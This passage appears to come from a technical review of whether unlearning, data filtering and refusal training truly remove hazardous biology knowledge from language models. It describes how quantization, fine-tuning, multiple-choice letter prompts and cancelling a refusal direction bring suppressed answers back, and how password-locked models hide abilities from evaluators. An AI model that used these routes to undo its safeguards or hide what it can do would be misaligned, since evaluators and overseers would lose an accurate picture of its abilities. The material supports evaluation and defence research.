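### Recovery without relevant training text

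Another way to meet the objection is to fine-tune on text unrelated to the forgotten facts. Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, did this with a Llama-2 model that had learned a collection of BBC news articles. Its answers to questions about the articles scored 64.2 for overlap with the correct answers before unlearning and 40.2 after. Fine-tuning on a general set of chat examples, which were unlikely to overlap with the news articles, brought the score back to 58.1, recovering about 75% of the loss.

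Some of that gain probably came from the model recovering its general ability to answer questions. Unlearning had lowered its MMLU score from 40.0% to 33.2%, and the chat training restored it to 40.8%. But a model trained without the forgotten articles scored only 33.1 on the news questions, so better question-answering alone is unlikely to explain a score of 58.1.

Quantization reduces a model's memory use without any training, by storing each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit format allows only 16 different values, and the simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest one. This rounding uses no text, so it can't teach the model anything.

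Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantization, which rounds a model's weights to lower precision, can undo unlearning. Models unlearned with methods designed to keep them useful retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Rounding to 8 bits changed little.

Their experiment on the Harry Potter novels included a control. They gave models the start of a passage and scored how closely the continuation matched the real text, from 0 to 100.

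| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| The same model after unlearning | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |

The unlearning method here was gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on other text. At full precision, the unlearned model reproduced the novels no better than a model trained without them. Rounded to 4 bits, it regained most of its ability to reproduce them, while the model trained without them gained nothing. If that model's score is the baseline, like chance on a four-option test, the 4-bit unlearned model had about 86% of the 4-bit original's knowledge [(75.6 − 13.6) / (85.3 − 13.6)].

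Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how little unlearning changes the model's weights. Suppose weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, and unlearning moves one from 0.31 to 0.33. Rounding erases the change, because both values round to 0.3. A weight that starts at 0.3 has to move by more than 0.05, half a rounding step, before its rounded value changes. If unlearning leaves most weights within the same rounding interval, the rounded model will closely resemble the rounded original, which still has the knowledge.

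Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured how much unlearning changed the weights of a Llama-2 model trained on the news articles. Unlearning with gradient difference changed each weight by about 0.00003 on average, while the 4-bit rounding step was 0.268. More than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. At 8 bits, about 99% of the weights also rounded to the same value, yet Zhang and colleagues found that 8-bit models mostly stayed unlearned. Small changes can survive because rounding enlarges some of them. In the example above, a weight that moves from 0.34 to 0.36 jumps from 0.3 to 0.4 when rounded, so a change of 0.02 becomes 0.1. If weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, a shift of 0.02 pushes one in five across a boundary. The average change after rounding is then 0.1 / 5 = 0.02, the same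 as before rounding.

*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) attributes the recovery of unlearned answers after quantization to the software used for unlearning. Two public codebases, including the one from Zhang and colleagues, stored weights by default in a 16-bit format that cannot register very small updates, so 83% to 95% of the trained weights never changed. The changes that did register were concentrated in weights near zero, where some 4-bit formats erase them. On this account, quantization is less of a threat to unlearning in general than the first results suggested, but the recovered answers must still have come from the weights.

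*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) and *KUDA* (2026) present other unlearning methods that do better, with effects that largely persist after rounding to 4 bits.

### How quickly a model learns new facts

The speed of recovery is another clue to whether a fact was already stored, because models learn new facts slowly from fine-tuning. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted simple questions by whether PaLM 2-S, a Google model, already knew the answers. They tried ten prompts per question, each with different worked examples, and took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right.

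They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts, and it learned to reproduce the known ones much faster. When accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. It learned them all within 50 passes, but had become worse at recalling other facts it knew before the fine-tuning.

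The study also resembles a test with T and V, since the final questions concerned facts that were not in the training data. One version of the training set contained only facts that greedy decoding had sometimes got right. When training on it was stopped at the best development accuracy, the model correctly answered 69.9% of test questions about other facts of this kind, but only 1.0% of those about unknown facts. No training set raised accuracy on unknown facts above 3.2%. The model answered in free text, so guessing contributed little. Fine-tuning seems to have helped the model use what it had stored while teaching it almost nothing about facts outside the training set.

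When hundreds of answers return quickly, this therefore suggests that the model had stored them. But this evidence comes from only one model, and it doesn't establish how quickly answers must return to show that they were stored. An unlearned fact might also count as unknown by this definition, since the model might never produce it in 170 attempts. Deeb and Roger make a related criticism of tests that count training steps until knowledge returns. Without a baseline, no number of steps separates a hidden fact from a new one, and a defence that merely slows fine-tuning can make a stored fact look new.

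## Models trained on filtered data, where low scores were mostly real

Researchers have built models that never learned a subject by keeping it out of the pretraining data. Because these models have no knowledge of the subject to recover, they provide a baseline that tests of relearning speed otherwise lack. Their low scores have held up much better than those of unlearned models.

### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

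Document filtering discards every document that a word list or classifier flags as being about the unwanted subject. This removes harmless text too, since a long article on farming may have only one paragraph about a disease. It also misses passages on the subject in documents that look harmless overall, and models can learn from very short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from the few French phrases in its English training documents.

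Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore compared document filtering with two ways of filtering individual tokens. In loss masking, the flagged tokens stay in the text, but training ignores how well the model predicts them. As a formula, training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(token *i* | earlier tokens), summed over unflagged tokens only

If the phrase "insert the catheter" is flagged in a document, the model still reads those words and can use them to predict what follows, but it is never trained to produce them. It may learn something about them from seeing them as context. Token removal prevents this by also replacing each flagged token with a placeholder, which leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

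### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents on hazardous biology out of the training data for several models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

The filters used a list of 6,178 specialist terms that another language model had extracted from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology. The strong filter discarded every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter differed only in the final stage, where a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless, which reduced the share discarded to 5%. Even running the classifier in both stages would have added less than 1% to the training computation.

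O'Brien and colleagues also tried to account for clues in the answer options. Three other models all picked the right answer to 405 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions without seeing the question, so the researchers scored the remaining 868 separately. In another test, they left the options out of the prompt and compared the log-probabilities the model gave to the text of the four answers, adjusted for length.

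| Questions | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 405 answerable from the options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 asked with the options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

Both filtered models scored close to chance with the options hidden, but nine or ten points above it on the 868 questions. Subtler clues in the options are a more likely explanation for this advantage than hazardous facts slipping through the filter, because the advantage almost disappeared when the models could not compare the options. Filtering barely reduced general knowledge. The unfiltered model scored 44.9% on MMLU, compared with 43.2% for the model with the strong filter and 44.8% for the one with the weak filter.

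Filtering could also have lowered the scores by removing practice with exam questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the word list flagged. On the 868 questions, the weakly filtered model rose from 33.9% to 35.8% and the unfiltered one from 43.6% to 45.6%, so the gap stayed just under ten points. If the weakly filtered model had known the facts and only struggled with the format, the gap should have narrowed.

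### Fine-tuning the filtered models

The contrast between filtering and unlearning was clearest after fine-tuning on unrelated text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on Wikipedia articles, and the models' scores on hazardous biology did not improve. The same training quickly undid the suppression in an unfiltered model that they had treated with circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues' comparison lists as representation rerouting.

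O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens on WMDP's forget set, which could teach the models the tested facts as well as bring out any they already knew. The filtered models still withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had. The researchers don't claim this would stop a determined attacker, who could train for longer at little extra cost. They think finding good training text may be harder for an attacker than running the training.

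Other results show how easily a multiple-choice score can rise without any gain in knowledge. An adjustment to the filtered models' activations, tuned on 32 separate questions, was surprisingly effective at raising scores when the answer options were visible but failed when they were hidden. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added biology papers to the training data that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to contain false information. They expected scores to fall, but scores often rose. False papers should not teach correct answers, so they suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit clues in the test.

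The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. They performed well on 1,000 new questions written from paper abstracts when the relevant abstract came with the question. Because the prompt contained the answer, this doesn't show that the models knew more than their default scores showed. It still matters for safety, since a model with a search tool may find the missing facts. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no defence withstood the combination of fine-tuning and a supplied abstract.

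These models were weak for their size. Even the unfiltered one scored 52.8% on the full biology test, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. It is less clear whether filtering would leave a more capable model equally ignorant, because it might infer more from the remaining data. Some developers of stronger models have also filtered their data, including OpenAI for gpt-oss, but O'Brien and colleagues found no precise public account of what any of them removed.

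### Relearning after token filtering

Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology, a related subject. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest ones trained on filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams.

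The main measure was loss on medical text, the average of −log P over its tokens, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. By this measure, token removal left the 1.8-billion-parameter model no better at medicine than an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. The factor was about 30 for document filtering.

They then fine-tuned each model, along with one unlearned with RMU for comparison, on medical papers until its loss matched that of the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, loss masking took three times as many, and document filtering took 1.5 times as many. The RMU model started with a much higher loss, but that loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually.

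### What the shape of a recovery curve can reveal

A sudden recovery suggests hidden knowledge because learning separate facts takes separate evidence. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and each training document contains the answer to one of them. After five documents, a model without this knowledge should gain about five answers, or half a percentage point, and its score should keep climbing as it reads more. If a model has the facts but a single mechanism blocks them all, the same five documents may disrupt that mechanism and bring back hundreds of answers. Its score then levels off near the old one. The RMU version of Zephyr fits the second pattern.

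Individual facts show a similar difference. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their catalogue numbers, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Beforehand, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having some stored knowledge of the term if at least one answer was right, which is unlikely to happen by luck with numbers that long. The model learned these terms after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, compared with 11.4 for the rest. It also learned terms with more disease annotations faster, but stored knowledge still predicted faster learning after the researchers controlled for three measures of how common each term was.

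Loss curves are harder to interpret than counts of correct answers, because loss also falls when a model learns the vocabulary and style of a subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model with about a billion parameters on data without medical documents. It matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. That is too little text to learn medicine from, so most of the improvement was probably in vocabulary and style. The 1.5-fold difference between RMU and document filtering is therefore weak evidence about stored facts. The 13-fold difference for token removal is stronger evidence, but part of it may come from the model having to learn medical words it had hardly ever read.

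A model whose score rises slowly during retraining may still have some of the knowledge. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), speech models trained on German and then on another language relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than models with no earlier German training needed to learn it. The difference was so small that it could be detected only by comparing the two groups. It shrank when the researchers exchanged the models' early layers, which suggests that the trace of German was stored there.

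### Unlearning methods that resist relearning

Some newer unlearning methods also make recovery slow or incomplete. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ordinary unlearning installs one shared "inhibitor" for all the targeted facts, so retraining on a few of them switches it off for the rest. Its method, Layered Unlearning, divides the facts at random into sets A, B and C. It first unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. Several separate inhibitors should then suppress A, and fine-tuning on C should leave some of them intact.

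One experiment used Zephyr-7B and WMDP questions. After unlearning, the model was fine-tuned on one set and tested on another. The fine-tuning data were either multiple-choice questions or ordinary text.

| Fine-tuned on → tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, text | Layered RMU, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| A → C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Average of all six pairings | 42.5% | 38.5% | 47.3% | 46.5% |

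Layering protected A well against someone who had only the questions in C, but it did not protect C against someone who had the questions in A. Across all six pairings, layering lowered average accuracy after relearning by four points when the fine-tuning used questions and by less than one point when the fine-tuning used text. It worked better with SimNPO, a method related to NPO, lowering the average from about 51% to 42% with either kind of fine-tuning.

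These results suggest that most of the facts were still there. Most of C's facts must have survived, since accuracy on C returned to 50% or more after fine-tuning on A. A's facts probably survived too, because text about C still raised accuracy on A to 36%, well above chance. Qian and colleagues' own explanation also involves several inhibitors that block facts rather than erase them.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), the minor-directions method from Xiao and colleagues, is harder to judge because most of the resistance it showed together with CIR came from CIR. CIR is an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates themselves. On the cybersecurity questions, a model unlearned with MLP Breaking alone returned to 55.8%, nearly its original 57.6%. The score was 52.0% with MCU added, 37.2% with CIR added instead, and 31.6% with both.

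Xiao and colleagues also derive how fast retraining should undo the changes in each direction *k* of the activations:

share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* · σ*ₖ*² · *T*)

Here σ*ₖ*² is how much the activations vary along that direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps, and *c* is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance needs a hundred times as many steps for the same recovery. By the formula alone, recovery would take longer but could still be nearly complete, since the share approaches 1 as *T* grows. Xiao and colleagues add that updates along minor directions tend to cancel out across training examples, so even unlimited retraining might not reliably reverse the changes. Quantization might still bring the facts back, but they have not tested this.

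Glarou and Jaggi's main experiment is the best evidence that resistance to learning differs from ignorance. They trained a second billion-parameter model on the same filtered data, but at regular intervals they also applied gradient ascent to some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. This model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss, about 20 times as many as the model trained with filtering alone, even though it had seen more medical text during pretraining. Filtering alone had already made the first model about as ignorant as missing data could, so the extra resistance must have come from an obstacle to learning. The 2.09 million tokens were still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

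An unlearned model that relearns faster than a filtered one has therefore probably kept some of the knowledge. If it relearns more slowly, something is hindering its training, and the facts may or may not still be in the weights. One way to avoid this ambiguity is to train a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) did this, and the copy behaved the same way but relearned the forgotten skills, Korean and arithmetic, much more slowly than the original. Because the copy had none of the original's weights, it could have inherited only what the unlearned model's outputs still revealed.

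## WMDP questions refused in free text but answered as multiple choice

Unlike data filtering, refusal training leaves hazardous facts in a model, and whether it lowers a knowledge score depends heavily on the test's format. Some chat models refuse a hazardous question when asked for a free-text answer but choose the right answer when given four options and asked to reply with a letter.

### The same questions with and without options

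Epifantsev and colleagues asked two open-weight chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, every WMDP question both as multiple choice and in free text. For the free-text version, they removed the answer options and reworded the 830 questions that depended on them, for example changing "Which of the following genes" to "What genes".

The researchers sampled ten free-text answers to each question from Llama and eight from Qwen, then searched them for phrases such as "I cannot". Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen 1.3%. They sorted Llama's questions into those it never refused, those it refused one to five times out of ten, and those it refused at least six times. Qwen refused too rarely for this, so they split its questions into those it refused at least once and those it never refused.

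Llama's multiple-choice accuracy was about the same however often it refused the questions in free text. If it knew less about the questions it refused, its accuracy on them should have been lower. In some subjects, it did at least as well on the questions it mostly refused as on those it never refused. Lucky guesses can't explain this, because Llama would have scored lower on questions it could only guess at. Both models almost never refused in multiple choice, even on questions that Llama usually refused in free text.

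Epifantsev and colleagues counted the free-text refusals but did not grade the free-text answers. Picking a fact out of a list is easier than recalling it, so it is unclear how many of the refused questions Llama could have answered without seeing the options.

Both models are small, but larger ones also combine high WMDP scores with frequent refusals. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models, some of them tested both with and without reasoning. Their WMDP-Bio scores ranged only from 71.6% to 87.7%, but they refused between 12.8% and 95.6% of the biology prompts in SOSBench, a free-text test about hazards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode had the highest refusal rate and one of the highest WMDP-Bio scores, 87.1%. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest refusal rate and scored 84.4%. The two tests use different questions, so these results can't show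 that a model refused and answered the same one, but they do show that a model can refuse almost all free-text biology prompts and still score near the top on multiple-choice questions.

### How asking for a letter prevents refusal

To find out why the format matters, Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens, which estimates from the activations at each layer which token the model will output. In multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 of Llama's 32 layers, and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. Almost all of Llama's refusals began with "I", as in "I can't". On questions Llama mostly refused in free text, the probability of "I" rose more gradually, starting at about layer 11. In multiple choice, it stayed near zero at every layer.

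The proposed explanation is that choosing a letter interferes with the slower process of refusal, because the model settles on an answer before a refusal would normally become likely.

The researchers also measured how strongly each question activated the model's refusal behaviour. Earlier work had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations, which anyone with access to the activations can estimate by subtraction:

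refusal direction = mean activations on refused prompts − mean activations on answered prompts

They estimated this direction from a separate set of prompts, then calculated its cosine similarity to the activations on each WMDP question. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. At layer 11 of Llama, the questions it mostly refused had a similarity of about 0.11 to 0.12 in free text and 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple choice. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and a set of clearly harmful ones about 0.34. By this measure, hazardous questions in multiple-choice format were barely distinguishable from harmless prompts.

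The evidence from Qwen is much weaker. Its similarities were close to zero in both formats, and it refused only 67 questions, so Epifantsev and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Even in Llama, the timing doesn't quite fit the explanation, because the refusal signal was already weak at layer 11, before the correct letter became likely at layer 15. So something in the prompt must have weakened the signal before the model chose a letter.

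The instruction to reply with a letter seems to be what gets Llama to answer in multiple choice instead of refusing. The researchers took 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in free text but got right in multiple choice. When they showed the options without that instruction, the probability of starting a refusal was still about 0.5. Adding the instruction cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Only telling the model that the question was multiple choice had much less effect.

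They also disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. These results support the idea that answering and refusing compete, but the refusal probability remained far below the 0.5 that Llama had shown without the instruction. In Qwen, refusals did not return.

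### Refusal training that also affects multiple choice

Some refusal training also works on multiple-choice questions. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B to refuse hazardous biology questions, including multiple-choice ones, and its WMDP-Bio score fell from 79.2% to 1.9%.

The model scored so far below chance because it refused nearly every question and refusals earned no credit. Ignorance alone would have left it near chance. The DPO-trained Zephyr had also learned to refuse, but it scored near chance because its evaluators considered only the four answer letters.

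Headroom therefore depends on the scoring format as well as the model. Ordinary refusal training can create a lot of headroom in free text but none in multiple choice. The training Lee and colleagues used created headroom in both, although an evaluator who compared only the four answer letters might have found much less of it.

After the same training, the model's average over biology, virology and non-science subjects in MMLU fell from 79.7% to 47.9%. At least part of this drop also came from refusals rather than lost knowledge, because the model had started refusing harmless questions, including 97 of the 166 on virology.

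### Counting refusals as wrong answers

Suppose that Model A can answer 70 out of 100 free-text questions. Refusal training makes it decline 60 of the 100, whether or not it knows the answer, and it gets 70% of the other 40 right. Its score is

(1 − refusal rate) × accuracy when it answers = 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%

Model B never refuses but can answer only 35 of the 100 questions, so it scores 35%. These scores make B look more knowledgeable than Model A, which can answer twice as many of the questions.

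An evaluator can correct for this by dividing right answers by questions answered, which gives 28 / 40 = 70% for Model A. This works only if refusals are unrelated to whether the model knows the answer. If A had refused mainly the difficult questions, the corrected score would be too high. Without assuming that refusals are unrelated to knowledge, the evaluator can say only that A knows the answers to between 28 and 88 of the questions, because it might have known any number of the 60 it refused.

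Refusal training and unlearning can also produce similar scores for different reasons. Lee and colleagues gave WMDP-Bio questions without the answer options to several versions of Qwen2.5-14B, and a language model classified each response as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They retrained the refusal version on free-text examples for this test. The last column of the table shows the share of responses that were correct, excluding refusals.

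| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | Correct | Refused | Incorrect | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7% | 0.5% | 56.7% | 43% |
| Refusal training | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.4% | 37% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 8.4% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 8% |
| Unlearning with NPO | 2.5% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 3% |

Refusal training and NPO left almost the same share of correct answers. But when the refusal-trained model answered, it was right nearly as often as the original model, while the NPO model was nearly always wrong. The refusal-trained model answered so few questions that its 37% accuracy on them is only a rough estimate. Even so, an evaluator can learn much more by counting refusals and errors separately than from the score alone.

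Refusals can also change how leading models rank. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, excludes refusals from the scores it reports. On World Class Biology, its free-text test of very specialised knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% and refused about 16% of the questions. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5, tested in April 2026, scored 53.2% and refused 4.9%. Counting refusals as wrong would reverse their order, lowering GPT-5.4 to about 48% and GPT-5.5 to about 51%.

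The correction becomes unreliable when a model refuses most of a test. Claude Opus 4 beat the pre-release GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's test of knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, but it refused more than 90% of the questions, so its score reflects only a small and possibly unusual part of the test. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of biology assistants, reports refusals separately from correct WMDP-Bio answers.

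### Why developers test helpful-only models

Developers can't calculate what a model would have written if it hadn't refused, so they test helpful-only models and grade the missing answers directly. These tests also help developers judge risk, because users sometimes get around refusals and developers need to know what those users would gain.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) compares the released version of its web-research model with a "pre-mitigation" version that lacked the safety training added before release. On long free-text questions about creating biological threats, the pre-mitigation version scored above 20% in every category, while the released version refused and scored 0%. On a multiple-choice test of virology troubleshooting, the pre-mitigation version scored 62% and the released version 55%. Both scored 90% on multiple-choice questions from WMDP's biology section.

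For the same pair of models, headroom was at least 20 points on the long questions and zero on WMDP. The comparison is imperfect because the tests covered different questions and the models differed in other parts of their later training. Both models could also search the web during the multiple-choice tests, and WMDP is public there. Still, an evaluator who looked only at WMDP would have seen no effect from the safety training.

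OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports that SecureBio tested ordinary and helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and of o3, an earlier reasoning model, on several sets of biology questions.

| Test | GPT-5, helpful-only | GPT-5, ordinary | o3, helpful-only | o3, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (text only) | 40.6% | 46.0% | 40.4% | 44.8% |
| Human pathogens | 42.9% | 53.7% | 46.0% | 58.3% |
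| Molecular biology | 48.2% | 48.0% | 41.1% | 49.2% |
| World Class Biology | 46.6% | 47.6% | 47.3% | 44.1% |

The ordinary versions rarely or never refused these questions, so using a helpful-only version could do little to raise scores. In most cases the helpful-only version scored lower, by as much as 12 points. These results suggest testing both versions and taking the higher score, rather than treating the helpful-only score as the upper limit of what a model knows, as developers sometimes do.

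The ordinary GPT-5, however, refused every prompt in SecureBio's long-form and agentic evaluations, so those tests did not measure its ability. The helpful-only version scored 0.825 out of 1 on a long-form virology task, almost the same as the helpful-only o3.

Evaluators who can't use a helpful-only version of a model may be unable to interpret their results. SecureBio tested the pre-release GPT-5.5 with the external biology filter switched off, but the model still had its own refusal training. It refused no questions on the virology and molecular biology tests, but on most of a set of protein-design tasks it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remaining runs. Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during training, alongside snapshots with safety training.

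### What removing refusals does to knowledge

Fine-tuning a finished model or editing its activations as it runs can remove refusals while leaving most of its knowledge intact. When Epifantsev and colleagues cancelled the refusal direction in Llama's activations, the model became less likely to refuse free-text questions, but the probabilities of its multiple-choice answers hardly changed. If refusals and facts had depended on the same part of the activations, removing the refusals should have damaged the facts. This evidence is fairly narrow, since an edit could leave multiple-choice answers unchanged and still make long answers worse.

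The GPT-5 and o3 results come closest to measuring a loss of ability in leading models. But the ordinary GPT-5 snapshot dated from July 13 and the helpful-only one from July 26, and their training may have differed in more than refusals. The 11-point gap on human pathogens could therefore reflect the removal of refusals, other training differences, or both. Fine-tuning can also aim to increase hazardous knowledge, as it did in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, and then a higher score no longer shows what the original model knew.

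Removing safety refusals may also weaken the refusals models give when they lack the information to answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of closely matched prompts, such as requests for the phone number of an invented person or a real one. In all six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were similar, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79.

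They also trained probes, small classifiers run on the model's activations, to recognise one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. Probes trained on safety refusals recognised refusals due to missing knowledge with 80% to 86% accuracy. In the other direction, accuracy was only 58% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

A method that suppresses safety refusals might also make a model attempt questions it would otherwise have declined because it didn't know the answer. The model would refuse less often, but many of its new answers would be guesses. Evaluators should therefore measure recovered knowledge by the increase in correct answers, not the drop in refusals.

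### Partial answers that look like ignorance

A refusal such as "I can't help with that" is easy to spot. Newer safety training often produces a partial answer instead, which is harder to distinguish from ignorance.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model three kinds of response. It can answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest a safer alternative. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training favours those with higher rewards, then refines this behaviour. Each response receives a reward of

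reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness and safety are each scored from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. A full answer to a hazardous question might be perfectly helpful but seriously unsafe, so it would get 1 × 0 = 0. A refusal is safe but nearly useless, so it might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the general explanation, even if it knows the details.

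Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training on 620 prompts related to biological risk. In an experiment that changed only the safety training, the two models were about equally safe. Among safe responses, those from the model trained on safe completions scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

That is good for users but awkward for a knowledge test. If a question asks for a specific gene and the model accurately describes the general class of genes instead, a grader will mark the answer wrong. A search for phrases such as "I cannot" won't identify the response as a refusal, so correcting the score for refusals won't help. A model that didn't know the gene might write much the same paragraph. Comparing the answer with that of a helpful-only version is one way to tell whether the model knew the gene.

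Other developers seem to use similar methods. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) mentions training techniques for certain domains similar to those in a 2025 paper by Yuan and others, apparently the same one.

The opposite mistake can occur when a response opens with a refusal and then supplies much of what the user asked for. When SecureBio asked the pre-release GPT-5.5 to plan a protein-design workflow, the model made a refusal statement in every run but often went on to suggest an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original task. SecureBio's refusal-corrected score excludes such runs even when they earned points, which discards evidence of the model's knowledge.

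### How much refusal rates vary between models

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) measured how often 52 models from ten developers refuse biology questions. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts, of which 398 ask for information that the researchers think models should withhold from general users. The other 144 are about ordinary biology or harmless aspects of sensitive subjects. Each model received every prompt ten times.

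DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the 398 hazardous prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. Models from the same developer also differed widely, as Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%.

Differences in refusal rate this large could overwhelm any difference in knowledge. A model that would answer 80% of a hazardous free-text test correctly if it never refused would score about 76% (0.944 × 80) with DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate and about 3% (0.036 × 80) with Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Refusal rates can also change with the language of the question, which would widen the range of possible scores.

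BioTIER counts a response as a refusal if it offers only generic or related information instead of the specific information the user requested. This catches safe completions that a search for refusal phrases would miss, but it may also count a vague answer from a model that lacks the knowledge as a refusal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies BioTIER to a newer model, counts a substantive but incorrect answer as a non-refusal, so a low refusal rate on this benchmark does not show whether the answers are right.

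Refusal rates can also change quickly. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and again on July 2. Claude Opus 4.8's refusal rate barely changed, but GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. None of Gemini's refusals in May came from safeguards in the service through which users reach the model, but almost all of them did in July. Gemini's free-text score could therefore have dropped sharply between May and July without any change to the model's weights.

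## Password-locked models as a test of fine-tuning

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score on a knowledge test from 40% to 55%. Nobody can look up how much the model knew, so we can't tell directly whether fine-tuning brought out all of it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a model can get the same default score whether an ability is hidden or missing. A score from before unlearning is only a rough guide to what the model still knows, because unlearning may have destroyed some of the knowledge. A helpful-only version is also an imperfect comparison, because it may differ from the released model in more than its refusals.

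Some researchers therefore build models whose hidden ability they can measure. They train a password-locked model to answer well when the prompt contains a particular password and badly when it doesn't. The weights are the same in both cases, so the model's score with the password shows what it can still do when locked. An elicitation method must raise the model's score on prompts without the password, and its recovered share is the fraction of the gap between the two scores that it closes.

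*Password-locked models*, an early Redwood Research post on the idea, proposed using such models to test evaluations on models that "aren't trying" and to learn how well an organisation could hide a model's abilities.

### How the lock works

Greenblatt and colleagues locked their models by fine-tuning them on two kinds of example at once:

training data = {question → poor answer} ∪ {password + question + password → good answer}

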